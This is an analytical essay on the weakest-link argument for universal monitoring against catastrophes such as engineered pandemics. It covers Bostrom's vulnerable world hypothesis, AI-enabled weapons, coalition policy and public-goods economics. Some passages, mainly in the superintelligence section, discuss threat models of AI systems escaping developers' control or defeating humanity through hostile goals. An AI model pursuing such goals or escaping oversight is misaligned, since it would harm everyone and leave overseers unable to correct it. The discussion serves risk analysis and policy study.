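# The weakest-link argument for universal coverage in preventing catastrophe

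## The claim that one unmonitored country is enough

The weakest-link argument for universal coverage concerns catastrophes that a few people could cause on purpose. The argument is that every country is only as safe as the least monitored one, so one gap can undo everyone else's precautions. The idea draws on the economic theory of public goods whose supply depends on the smallest contribution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a version of it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) for technologies that would let a handful of people devastate civilization. Writers on AI policy now apply it to weapons that AI makes easier to build.

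Suppose that 194 of the world's 195 countries closely monitor one dangerous activity, making DNA to order. Companies there must check who each customer is and whether the sequence ordered belongs to a dangerous germ, and the police investigate anything suspicious. The 195th country has no such rule. A man who wants to start a pandemic rents a laboratory there, buys what he needs from a local firm, and some months later releases a contagious virus at the airport. Within weeks it has reached the other 194 countries, whose checks could not catch him because he ordered nothing there.

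Whether the 194 countries wasted their effort depends on several assumptions behind the story, which are easier to judge one at a time.

### The argument in five premises

1. One successful attempt harms the whole world.
2. Somebody will make the attempt, and no threat of punishment will deter them.
3. An attacker can complete every step inside one territory.
4. The attackers are already in the unmonitored territory, or can travel there, or can use it from a distance.
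5. Nothing outside that territory stops the attack or contains the harm.

Conclusion: everyone's protection equals the protection of the least protected place.

If 194 countries each had a 99 percent chance of stopping an attempt on their own soil and one had no chance, the average would be about 98.5 percent. But according to the argument, all 195 countries would be only as safe as if none of them could stop an attempt.

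The conclusion needs all five premises. A car bomb doesn't satisfy premise 1 because it kills people in one street, so a country that lets bomb-makers work undisturbed mainly endangers itself and its neighbours. Premise 2 is about motive. Most people who could start a pandemic don't want to, and the prospect of prison would deter most of the others. Bostrom calls those who remain the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer severely for it. If there were no such people, certain punishment afterwards would be enough to deter everyone else, and nobody would need to monitor preparations.

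Premise 3 fails for the atomic bomb in most countries. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce. An attacker in a country that has neither must get the material from another country, where it may be guarded. The man in the DNA story did not have to look abroad, because a local firm sold him everything.

Premise 4 covers quite different situations. The attacker may live in the unmonitored country, move there because it is unmonitored, or stay at home and use its firms, by ordering a product by post or renting computers over the internet. Premise 5 rules out anything that could still prevent the catastrophe once the attacker has finished, such as a quarantine that holds or a vaccine that arrives early enough.

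People who use the argument seldom state all of this. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, criticizes a proposal to let a coalition of democracies coordinate the rules for advanced AI. He points out that a biological weapon that AI helped to design threatens people whatever side their governments are on, and so "risks that are global in consequence require governance that is global in reach." That conclusion does not follow from premise 1 alone. An asteroid strike would also be global in consequence, yet one country with a good enough rocket could prevent it for everybody. The research project AI Impacts (2016), following the economist Scott Barrett, lists asteroid defence among the goods that depend on the single best effort. A few lines later, Ryan gives the better reason that verification requires visibility where the risks are, which may be outside the coalition.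 This is much closer to premises 3 and 4.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a weaker claim in September 2026, when he told the UN Security Council that it faced a threat "that none can contain alone" (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). If he is right, no country can contain the threat by itself, but the others might still contain it if one country refused to take part.

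### Public goods, coverage and havens

Safety from a man-made pandemic is a public good in the economist's sense. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something that is available to all and that one party can use without leaving less for others. A global public good has worldwide benefits, and the paper's examples include a stable climate, disease eradication and a low risk of world war. Ocean fish stocks don't fit the definition, because each catch leaves fewer fish for everyone else.

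Nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of a world without pandemics, even if it pays for no monitoring. Each of the 195 countries therefore has a reason to let the others pay. Blomquist and colleagues attribute the short supply of such goods to this free-riding. How much damage one free-rider does depends on how the separate contributions combine into the level of protection everyone gets, which economists call the aggregation rule.

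Coverage is the share of places, people or activities that somebody monitors well enough to stop a planned attack. An unenforced law adds nothing to coverage, and neither does a camera whose pictures reach the police a week late. The share can differ greatly depending on what one counts.

Measured by country, coverage in the opening case is more than 99 percent. Measured by population, it depends on which country is missing, and is nearly 100 percent if that is Iceland but about 82 percent if it is India. If coverage is measured by a material or an activity, territory may hardly matter. If five firms in three countries made all the world's custom DNA, inspectors could cover the activity completely by watching those firms, even if the other 192 governments did nothing. Bostrom suggests a step in this direction when he proposes that a small number of closely monitored providers make DNA as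 a service, so that not just anybody can buy a synthesis machine. But if the only laboratory able to make some weapon is in the one unmonitored country, monitoring the other 194 covers none of the activity that matters.

The demand for "universal coverage" is ambiguous, and covering one activity everywhere may be far easier than covering the Earth's whole surface. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the success of international coordination on AI depends on whether it covers "the actors and activities relevant to the hazard", and does not call for identical regulation everywhere.

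A haven is a territory where nobody monitors the preparations for an attack, or where nobody stops them. The U.S. State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2008* (2009) apply the word to ungoverned, under-governed or ill-governed areas where terrorists can organize, plan and raise funds, and also to "non-physical areas", including the internet. Limiting the word to territory is clearer, because premise 4 already allows for attackers who use a territory from a distance.

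Well-governed countries can be havens too, not just failed states. Bostrom's example is a country with otherwise admirable institutions that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution gives them a right to privacy. A country can also be a haven for some threats and not others, for instance if it regulates explosives strictly but has no rules on DNA orders.

### AI-enabled weapons

An AI-enabled weapon is one that an AI system makes much easier to design, produce or deliver. The weapon itself need not contain any AI. A virus counts if its maker would have failed at some step without an AI model's advice. Malicious software written by a model also counts, as does a drone that steers itself to its target. A bomb does not count if its maker only used a chatbot to tidy up a shopping list, because that help is too minor.

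AI affects the argument mainly through premises 2 and 3. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, technical, financial and logistical barriers, together with nonproliferation efforts, have kept nuclear and biological weapons in the hands of a few states. If AI lowers those barriers, more of the people who want to cause a catastrophe will be able to attempt one, and more of them will be able to do so without materials or experts from another country.

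Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that the newest models already posed real risks to cybersecurity and that biological risks "may soon follow". In September he told the Security Council that the two main dangers were misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models that advance beyond their developers' ability to control them, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*. The five premises describe misuse. A model that escapes control may also do worldwide harm, but that danger does not require a human attacker looking for a place to operate.

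### Needing the last country, and gaining nothing without it

"One unmonitored country is enough" can mean that full safety from a threat requires coverage everywhere (the necessity claim) or that coverage short of universal reduces the risk by little or nothing (the no-value claim). The no-value claim is much stronger. The story of the 195th country illustrates the necessity claim well, but it does not establish the no-value claim, because it leaves out every attacker whom the other 194 countries caught.

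The necessity claim, that complete safety requires universal coverage, can be true even when the no-value claim, that partial coverage is worthless, is false. Both are true, or nearly true, of a dike. A gap floods the land behind it even if the rest of the dike is sound, though a narrow gap lets water in slowly and gives people time to leave. In a city of 100,000 houses where one front door is unlocked, only the necessity claim is true. The city cannot be completely safe from burglary until that door is locked, but the other 99,999 households still benefit from their locks.

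A burglary harms one household, whereas premise 1 is about harm to everybody. But locks could still help even if every house contained a switch that blacked out the whole city. If a burglar picks a house at random and goes home when he finds it locked, the locks cut his chance of causing a blackout from certainty to one in 100,000. They become worthless if he keeps trying doors until one opens, or if there are so many burglars that one of them is bound to pick the unlocked house. A flood is like both of these cases, because water presses on the whole length of the dike all the time.

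Shared harm is therefore not enough to establish the no-value claim. The necessity claim requires only that an attacker might turn up in the haven and succeed. The no-value claim requires either that the attackers whom other countries would have stopped go to the haven instead (or use it from afar), or that the haven has so many attackers of its own that one will almost surely succeed whatever the rest of the world does.

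For policy, the difference determines how much monitoring the last country is worth. Suppose a hypothetical threat carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year without monitoring, and monitoring works perfectly wherever it exists. If the no-value claim holds, monitoring 194 countries leaves the chance at about 1 percent, and adding the 195th brings it to zero. If instead the risk comes equally from attackers in each country, and they stay where they are, monitoring 194 countries cuts the chance to about 0.005 percent, and adding the 195th removes only that remainder.

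A full percentage point might justify sanctions, or even force, against a country that refuses. A two-hundredth of a point still comes to some 50,000 expected deaths a year for a catastrophe that would kill a billion people, but it is a much weaker reason for either. A government that accepts only the necessity claim has to compare compelling the last country with other uses of the same effort, such as better monitoring in countries that are already willing. If the no-value claim is true, the government hardly needs to make that comparison, because nothing else helps until the last country joins.

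Bostrom's position is more moderate than the slogan. For a technology that would let a single malicious user cause a pandemic that kills billions, he calls it unacceptable "if even a single state fails" to set up the necessary controls. He thus treats universal coverage as necessary in that case and demands it. But he does not claim that partial coverage is always worthless, since the same paper recommends background checks in some laboratories and limits on access to DNA synthesis as partial protection against a limited set of dangerous technologies.

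If the no-value claim is true of AI-enabled biological weapons, the coalition of democracies that Ryan criticizes would do next to nothing against them with its rules. If only the necessity claim is true, the rules would remove some of the risk but not all of it. There is no prospect of a body that could compel the last country to comply. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that the United States opposed a global regulatory body at the Security Council the next day. A country can oppose a global regulator and still monitor AI strictly at home.

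The claim that monitoring has no value unless it covers every country can also be used to argue against monitoring. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of Bostrom's paper, argues that surveillance that is not extremely effective would not be worth its costs and might create a false sense of security. Anyone who accepts the no-value claim and doubts that the last country will ever join has good reason to agree, and to advise the other 194 countries to stop monitoring.

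## Thought experiments: Bostrom's vulnerable world and the state that refuses

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray balls are technologies that do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

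Bostrom's main example, which he calls "easy nukes", starts from real history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear explosion had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

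Szilard could try to keep the discovery secret, but he would have to explain the danger to his colleagues to stop them publishing, and that would spread the secret. If the US government shut down university physics instead, the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The remaining option is to confiscate the ingredients, but no modern society can do without metal, and broken panes would lie about for years after a ban on glass. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, people flee the rest, and the police may shoot anyone they find with the materials.

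The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this story. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present world order, which he describes by three features:

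- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people belong to the apocalyptic residual.

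"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it, would very probably do so under present conditions. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today. He sees little hope in changing their minds, because he estimates that even halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The authorities would therefore have to catch them while they were preparing an attack. He imagines a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP.

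### One state without safeguards

The demand that every state take part comes from Bostrom's discussion of a germ that one malicious user could use to start a pandemic that kills billions. He calls a state that refuses the necessary safeguards "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but says the refusing state would impose a far larger risk on everyone else.

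The two risks differ in how far they spread as well as in size. Pirates on a lawless coast attack ships that come within reach, so other countries still gain from policing their own waters. But a contagious germ released in the refusing state would spread even to countries that had policed themselves perfectly.

Bostrom also requires more than universal membership. Each state must prevent malicious use "with virtually perfect reliability", so a state that monitored all its citizens and stopped 99 attempts out of 100 would still fail. By this standard, a careless inspector in a strict country is as serious a gap as a country with no inspectors. But he does not prescribe a method, and a state that could keep an essential ingredient out of private hands would meet the requirement without monitoring anyone.

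All of this supports the necessity claim but not the no-value claim. Bostrom writes that other states would have grounds for complaint. He mentions the possibility that attackers might move to wherever the rules are weakest only in an endnote about laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The United States vets the staff of such laboratories, but countries do not coordinate their rules globally, so bad actors could "shop around" for a laxer country. He does not estimate how many would.

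### How many attacks it takes

Bostrom's scenarios all end in devastation, but a single unmonitored country matters much more in some of them than in others.

In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people work for a year to make a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom expects civilization would probably not last more than a few years under the default condition. As evidence that somebody would try, he cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The scenario has the weakest-link form because a single team in the one uncovered country can kill billions worldwide. But we can't infer from it how much longer the world would last with 194 of 195 countries covered than with none.

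"Easy nukes" works differently because each bomb destroys only one city. Bostrom points out that one person would find it very hard to carry bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. Civilization falls in this scenario because hundreds of people, who need not know of each other, each destroy at least one city.

Suppose that 194 countries could stop these people and one could not. If one person in a million were like this, an unmonitored country of 10 million would have about ten of them. They might destroy several of its cities and smuggle a bomb or two abroad. That would be a horror, but most of the world's cities would survive. An unmonitored country of 1.4 billion would have about 1,400 such people, who could bring civilization down if they got enough bombs across the border. So it matters which country refuses. The other countries' precautions would still be worthwhile, because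 each bomb they intercepted would save a city.

In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius. No single person can do much damage, but a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, which Bostrom classes as a Type-2b vulnerability. Dangerous emissions take time to accumulate and governments can punish polluters afterwards, so he considers it tolerable if a few polluters "slip through the cracks". He still wants a global institution to make every state do its part, because some would otherwise free-ride on the costly cuts of others. But a country that refused would add only its own emissions, and every ton the others cut would still help.

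Of these three scenarios, only "moderately easy bio-doom" has the weakest-link form. Bostrom counts a technology as a Type-1 vulnerability if it makes moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. A single gap in coverage is enough for catastrophe only when one attack can do the extreme harm. A warning that AI will put weapons into many more hands addresses only how easy attacks become, so it supports the weakest-link argument only if a single use of one of those weapons could harm the whole world.

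### When governments are the danger

Monitoring citizens is of little use if the state itself is likely to attack. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack, above all missiles on submarines, and many strategists think this kept the peace. In his "safe first strike" thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would then have come through relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could have pushed both towards war. He calls this a Type-2a vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so.

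Even if all 195 governments controlled their populations perfectly, this danger would remain, because the governments themselves would launch the missiles. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control might make it worse. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

Useful coverage here would mean international inspectors at missile bases and weapons factories in far fewer countries. If only two superpowers have the weapons, inspecting both covers the whole threat, whether or not the other 194 countries sign. If one of the two refuses, inspecting those 194 achieves very little.

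### What Bostrom leaves open, and Hanson's doubts

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He does not recommend the freedom tag. He acknowledges that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he does not weigh these dangers against the protection that surveillance and world government would offer, or say whether the world should accept either. The passage about the single state describes only what safety from a particular kind of germ would require.

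In his November 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected to this omission in an early version of the paper. He argued that anyone who looks for overlooked benefits of stronger governance should also look for overlooked harms. He also doubted the warning, common in the tech world, that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

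He added to his post a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also added a remark by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies catastrophic risks and who had plotted an index of how deadly weapons are in theory. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

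Cost per death is a poor guide to weakest-link threats, though. Firing a thousand rifles takes a thousand people, and the police may catch some of them first. The weakest-link argument concerns the total harm one small group can do, so Sandberg's remark about support teams is more relevant. A commenter on Hanson's post replied that thieves don't pay to develop the weapons they steal, and claimed, without giving a source, that masses of Soviet warheads had lain unguarded after 1991. According to Bostrom, nobody believes that a terrorist group or any other non-state actor has ever had a nuclear weapon.

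The hypothesis doesn't depend on a trend. In the world of "easy nukes", a chart of small-group violence drawn in 1932 would have looked reassuring. A flat chart describes the balls already drawn and is only weak evidence about the next one. But without a trend there is also little evidence that a black ball is coming soon, which gives some force to Hanson's other worry. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and fears that extreme, unlikely scenarios also make bad policy. For every imagined catastrophe that would justify more governance, someone can imagine another that would justify less, such as a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Hanson was writing in 2018, so the record he had in mind can't show whether later AI models have made small groups more dangerous.

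A different objection is that "easy nukes" is an extreme case, since real weapons are usually harder to make. Bostrom considers a milder version, in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. He thinks the great majority of cities might then escape destruction, so the technology might not count as a vulnerability.

Or suppose that a bomb needed ordinary uranium but no enrichment. Many countries have uranium deposits, so it would be hard to keep such bombs from a determined government. Individuals would find it much harder to get uranium once governments had seized the mines. Wars would be more dangerous, and the strongest powers would probably police everyone else harshly. Civilization might still well survive, and securing each additional mine would leave less uranium for bombs.

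These milder cases are a good reply to anyone who argues from "easy nukes" that control is useless unless it is total. They don't answer the same argument made from "moderately easy bio-doom", which takes exactly as much work as Bostrom's milder bomb but is worse because the germ spreads by itself.

### Superintelligence built by anyone, anywhere

The best-known AI version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds a superintelligence using something like current techniques and the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. People who repeat the claim often leave out the condition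 about current techniques and understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a superintelligence would be deadly however much people had learned before building it.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarizes their reasoning. Engineers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to be strange and to leave little use for people. They think humanity would have no chance of winning a conflict with such a system.

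Like "moderately easy bio-doom", the argument assumes that one success anywhere harms everybody and that nothing done elsewhere contains the harm. But it doesn't require a malicious attacker. The people who build the system may want to cure diseases or make money, and would die with everyone else, so background checks for murderous intent would miss them.

This resembles what Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, where a technology carries a hidden risk and people who mean no harm go ahead with it because they misjudge the risk. His example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. However, he classifies a race to superintelligence as Type-2a when rivalry drives the developers. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

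Unlike the apocalyptic residual, the builders want to live, so governments can persuade or deter them. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, relies on this difference. A government that understood the danger would have no reason to build a superintelligence, and one that didn't would face an alliance of great powers prepared to use force. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble if it believed AI had a 95 percent chance of making it rich and powerful and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they think the true odds are far worse and that leaders can come to see this.

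A lot depends on whether they are right about the leaders. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. A government that puts the danger from superintelligence at 1 percent could reason the same way.

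Their proposed remedy falls far short of universal coverage. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also on the book's website, would require governments to keep any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility monitored by an international agency. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and leave those below 10<sup>22</sup> alone. Smaller stocks of chips could stay unmonitored as long as nobody combined them or used them for forbidden training. States outside the treaty could not have the restricted hardware, and members would help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to prevent development there.

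So even a danger that could come from "anyone, anywhere" may not require watching everyone. The draft covers one activity above a certain size, in every country, and leaves millions of computers uncovered because Yudkowsky and Soares consider them too weak to matter. It could work only if large amounts of computing power are hard to hide and the thresholds are about right. Yudkowsky and Soares call the thresholds guesses that need further study.

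Kraus thinks the central claim remains unproven. He asks how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, whether an AI with bad goals would really defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. If careful developers can make a safe one, only careless developers are dangerous, but the weakest-link problem would remain because one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If other AI systems and human defences could stop a hostile superintelligence, the argument would lose its last premise, and protective work in other countries would help even if one country built it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to keep those other systems on humanity's side. Kraus also suggests that visible disruptions before superintelligence, such as job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism, might alarm the public and move governments to act. He finds Yudkowsky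 and Soares's confidence premature, but grants that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### The coalition of democracies

Ryan criticizes the coalition that Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan in which democracies would share supply chains with one another, deny their adversaries access and tighten export controls on chips. Ryan objects that the dangers would cross the coalition's borders, and he doubts that outsiders would comply with rules they had no part in writing. He points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends, whereas Amodei treats universal participation as a longer-term aspiration.

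Ryan supplies a counter-argument himself. Limits on biological weapons have always been hard to verify, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. Nearly every country belongs to the convention, but it still has no inspection protocol, so its actual coverage is close to nil. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing better verification now, through the United Nations. But a nearly universal treaty without inspections may protect people less than a smaller agreement that has them.

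If dangerous models need chips that only a coalition's members can supply, the coalition can also use export controls to hinder the development of such models in countries that never joined. How well that works depends on where the world's AI computing power is. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues for such controls. If the United States and its allies stop China from evading them and from copying the abilities of American models, the company argues, they may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese competitors behind.

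A lead of a year or two would only postpone the danger, but the delay would still help. Bostrom notes that even a month's delay could matter if a technology adds to the risk every month until defences are ready. Members of the coalition could use the time to develop vaccines or ways to detect an outbreak early.

The coalition might also create a new danger. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which other countries see one country's defensive steps as aggression and arm themselves in response. In Bostrom's terms, measures against a Type-1 threat would then make a Type-2a threat worse. Ryan is right that a coalition can't guarantee safety from a danger that crosses its borders. It could still reduce that danger, but the reduction would have to outweigh any added risk of conflict with the countries it leaves out.

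### From a possible threat to a real one

"Moderately easy bio-doom" shows that a weakest-link threat is conceivable, so covering 99 percent of the world need not remove 99 percent of the risk. But the scenario has this form because Bostrom stipulates that five semi-skilled people can do the work in a year and that one release will kill billions. If the work took a staff of hundreds, or if most releases fizzled out, the same reasoning would give a different answer. We can't learn which of these is true of an actual germ by thinking about the scenario.

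A story also doesn't have to be physically possible to be useful. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, but in 1933 nobody had yet done the research that would rule it out. Even experts can badly misjudge a real device. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists calculated that their new hydrogen bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. It yielded 15, because one of the two forms of lithium in it, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, released more energy than the other.

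## Economic theory: goods whose supply depends on the smallest contribution

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an imaginary island called Anarchia. It is flat and has no government, and its citizens have divided it into wedges. Each owner decides how high to build the dike along his own stretch of coast. In a storm the sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods the whole island. A citizen who pays for a three-metre dike gets only one metre of protection if his neighbour's dike is one metre high.

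Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. This is right for some goods, since a ton of carbon dioxide that one country doesn't emit helps the climate about as much as a ton that another doesn't emit. The dike follows a different rule, and a third rule applies where one success is enough for everybody, as in the search for a cure for Ebola. If x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> are the contributions of n people or countries, and X is the level of the good that everyone gets, the three rules are:

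- Summation: X = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + ... + x<sub>n</sub>
- Weakest link: X = min x<sub>i</sub> (the smallest contribution)
- Best shot: X = max x<sub>i</sub> (the largest contribution)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses the defence of a city to illustrate three ways individual efforts can combine. The strength of a wall may depend on the total labour that goes into it, or on its height at the lowest point. If the city has several walls, one inside the other, only the strongest may matter. He adds that many real systems mix the three.

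The claim that partial coverage is worthless applies the weakest-link rule to monitoring. If coverage is partial, the smallest contribution is zero, so total protection is zero too. We can't tell from the formula whether protection against a man-made pandemic follows this rule.

### Between the sum and the minimum

Many goods lie between the sum and the minimum. Small contributions matter most, but larger ones still add something, and economists call these weaker-link goods. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range:

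G = (β<sub>1</sub>g<sub>1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + β<sub>2</sub>g<sub>2</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + ... + β<sub>n</sub>g<sub>n</sub><sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here G is the level of the good, the g's are the contributions and the β's are their weights. The number ρ (rho) determines how easily one contributor's effort can replace another's. If ρ and all the weights are 1, the formula is a plain sum. As ρ falls below 1, small contributions count for more, and as ρ approaches minus infinity, the result gets closer to the smallest contribution. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because the ease of replacement, measured in percentages, is the same at every level of effort.

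The formula is easy to work out by hand when ρ is −1 and each of the n weights is 1/n. It then gives the harmonic mean, which is the number of contributors divided by the sum of their values of 1/g. For four countries that contribute 10, 10, 10 and 1, that is 4 divided by 1.3, or 3.08. The table compares this result with those of the other rules, and shows what happens if a strong country doubles its effort, the weak one doubles its effort, or the weak one contributes nothing.

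| Rule | 10, 10, 10, 1 | 20, 10, 10, 1 | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 10, 10, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 31 | 41 | 32 | 30 |
| Best shot | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Weaker link, ρ = ½, weights ¼ | 6.87 | 8.70 | 7.43 | 5.63 |
| Weaker link, ρ = −1, weights ¼ (harmonic mean) | 3.08 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, the strong country's ten extra units achieve nothing. Under the harmonic-mean rule, they raise the result only from 3.08 to 3.2, while one extra unit from the weak country raises it to 5. A government that believed either rule would spend its next dollar on the weak country's dike.

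The last column matters more for the argument about havens. Giving up the strict minimum does not guarantee that partial coverage keeps some value. The harmonic mean also falls to zero when one country contributes nothing, and so does every version of the formula in which ρ is negative. If ρ is ½, the three strong countries still have more than four fifths of the protection they had before the weak one stopped. So calling protection a weaker-link good is not enough to answer the no-value claim, because one complete gap reduces some weaker-link goods to zero and only lowers the level of others.

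Hirshleifer's own formula for cases between the sum and the minimum never has this effect. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to his earlier paper, ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. The result is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. With weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, for example, contributions of 1, 10, 10 and 10 give 9.75, and if the country contributing 1 stops, the total drops only to 8.75.

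Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, find that such intermediate cases, including dike building, are common when countries act together. A low stretch of dike may let in less water if the stretches beside it are high, so even in Hirshleifer's example the outcome may depend less on the smallest contribution than his rule implies.

### Why free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule

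Hirshleifer found that a good is much less undersupplied under the weakest-link rule than under the summation rule, and that the shortfall is worst under the best-shot rule, where everyone can wait for somebody else to do the job. His conclusion about incentives is more hopeful than the usual one, since people who call a danger a weakest-link problem usually mean that the prospects for cooperation are poor. Under summation, a country that stops contributing saves its whole cost and, if it was one of 195 equal contributors, loses only 1/195 of the good. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that cuts its effort from 10 to 9 while everyone else stays at 10 lowers the level to 9 for everyone, including itself, and nobody else can make up the difference. He thought this explained why people are so often unselfish in disasters, when the survival of a community may depend on each person doing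 his duty.

But under this rule, everyone can also settle at a low level. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only his own contribution. If everyone on Anarchia builds one metre, nobody gains by building two, because the sea would still come in over the other stretches. If everyone builds two metres, nobody gains by dropping to one, provided two metres are worth their cost to him. Cornes and Hartley prove that any common level is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level preferred by whoever wants the good least. Everyone prefers the higher equilibria to the lower ones, but building makes sense for each person only if he trusts the others to build too.

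Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best equilibrium because it stands out. Cornes and Hartley doubt this, partly because experiments have not supported it and partly on theoretical grounds. Their weaker-link formula has only one equilibrium for any given ρ below 1. When they follow that equilibrium as ρ approaches minus infinity, where the formula becomes the minimum, they usually don't arrive at the best one. A group whose protection depends mostly on its weakest members may therefore end up with less protection than any of its members want.

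Even the best equilibrium can be too low if people differ. Hirshleifer had to correct his diagram of this case, which wrongly allowed for some trade-off between the efforts of two islanders, A and B. Once B builds higher than A, B's extra height is worth nothing to A. A will therefore match B only up to the height he would choose if the island's protection depended on his dike alone. If A wants two metres and B wants five, the result is two. B would like more, but only A can provide it, and A would lose by doing so unless B paid him.

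Countries also don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link*", introduce the problem with an example in which several countries try to keep a common enemy from getting advanced weapons. The enemy looks for the least guarded source and may then strike any of the countries. Each country knows its own guarding costs but can only guess the others'. It holds back because another country may have high costs and guard less, and any effort above the lowest is wasted.

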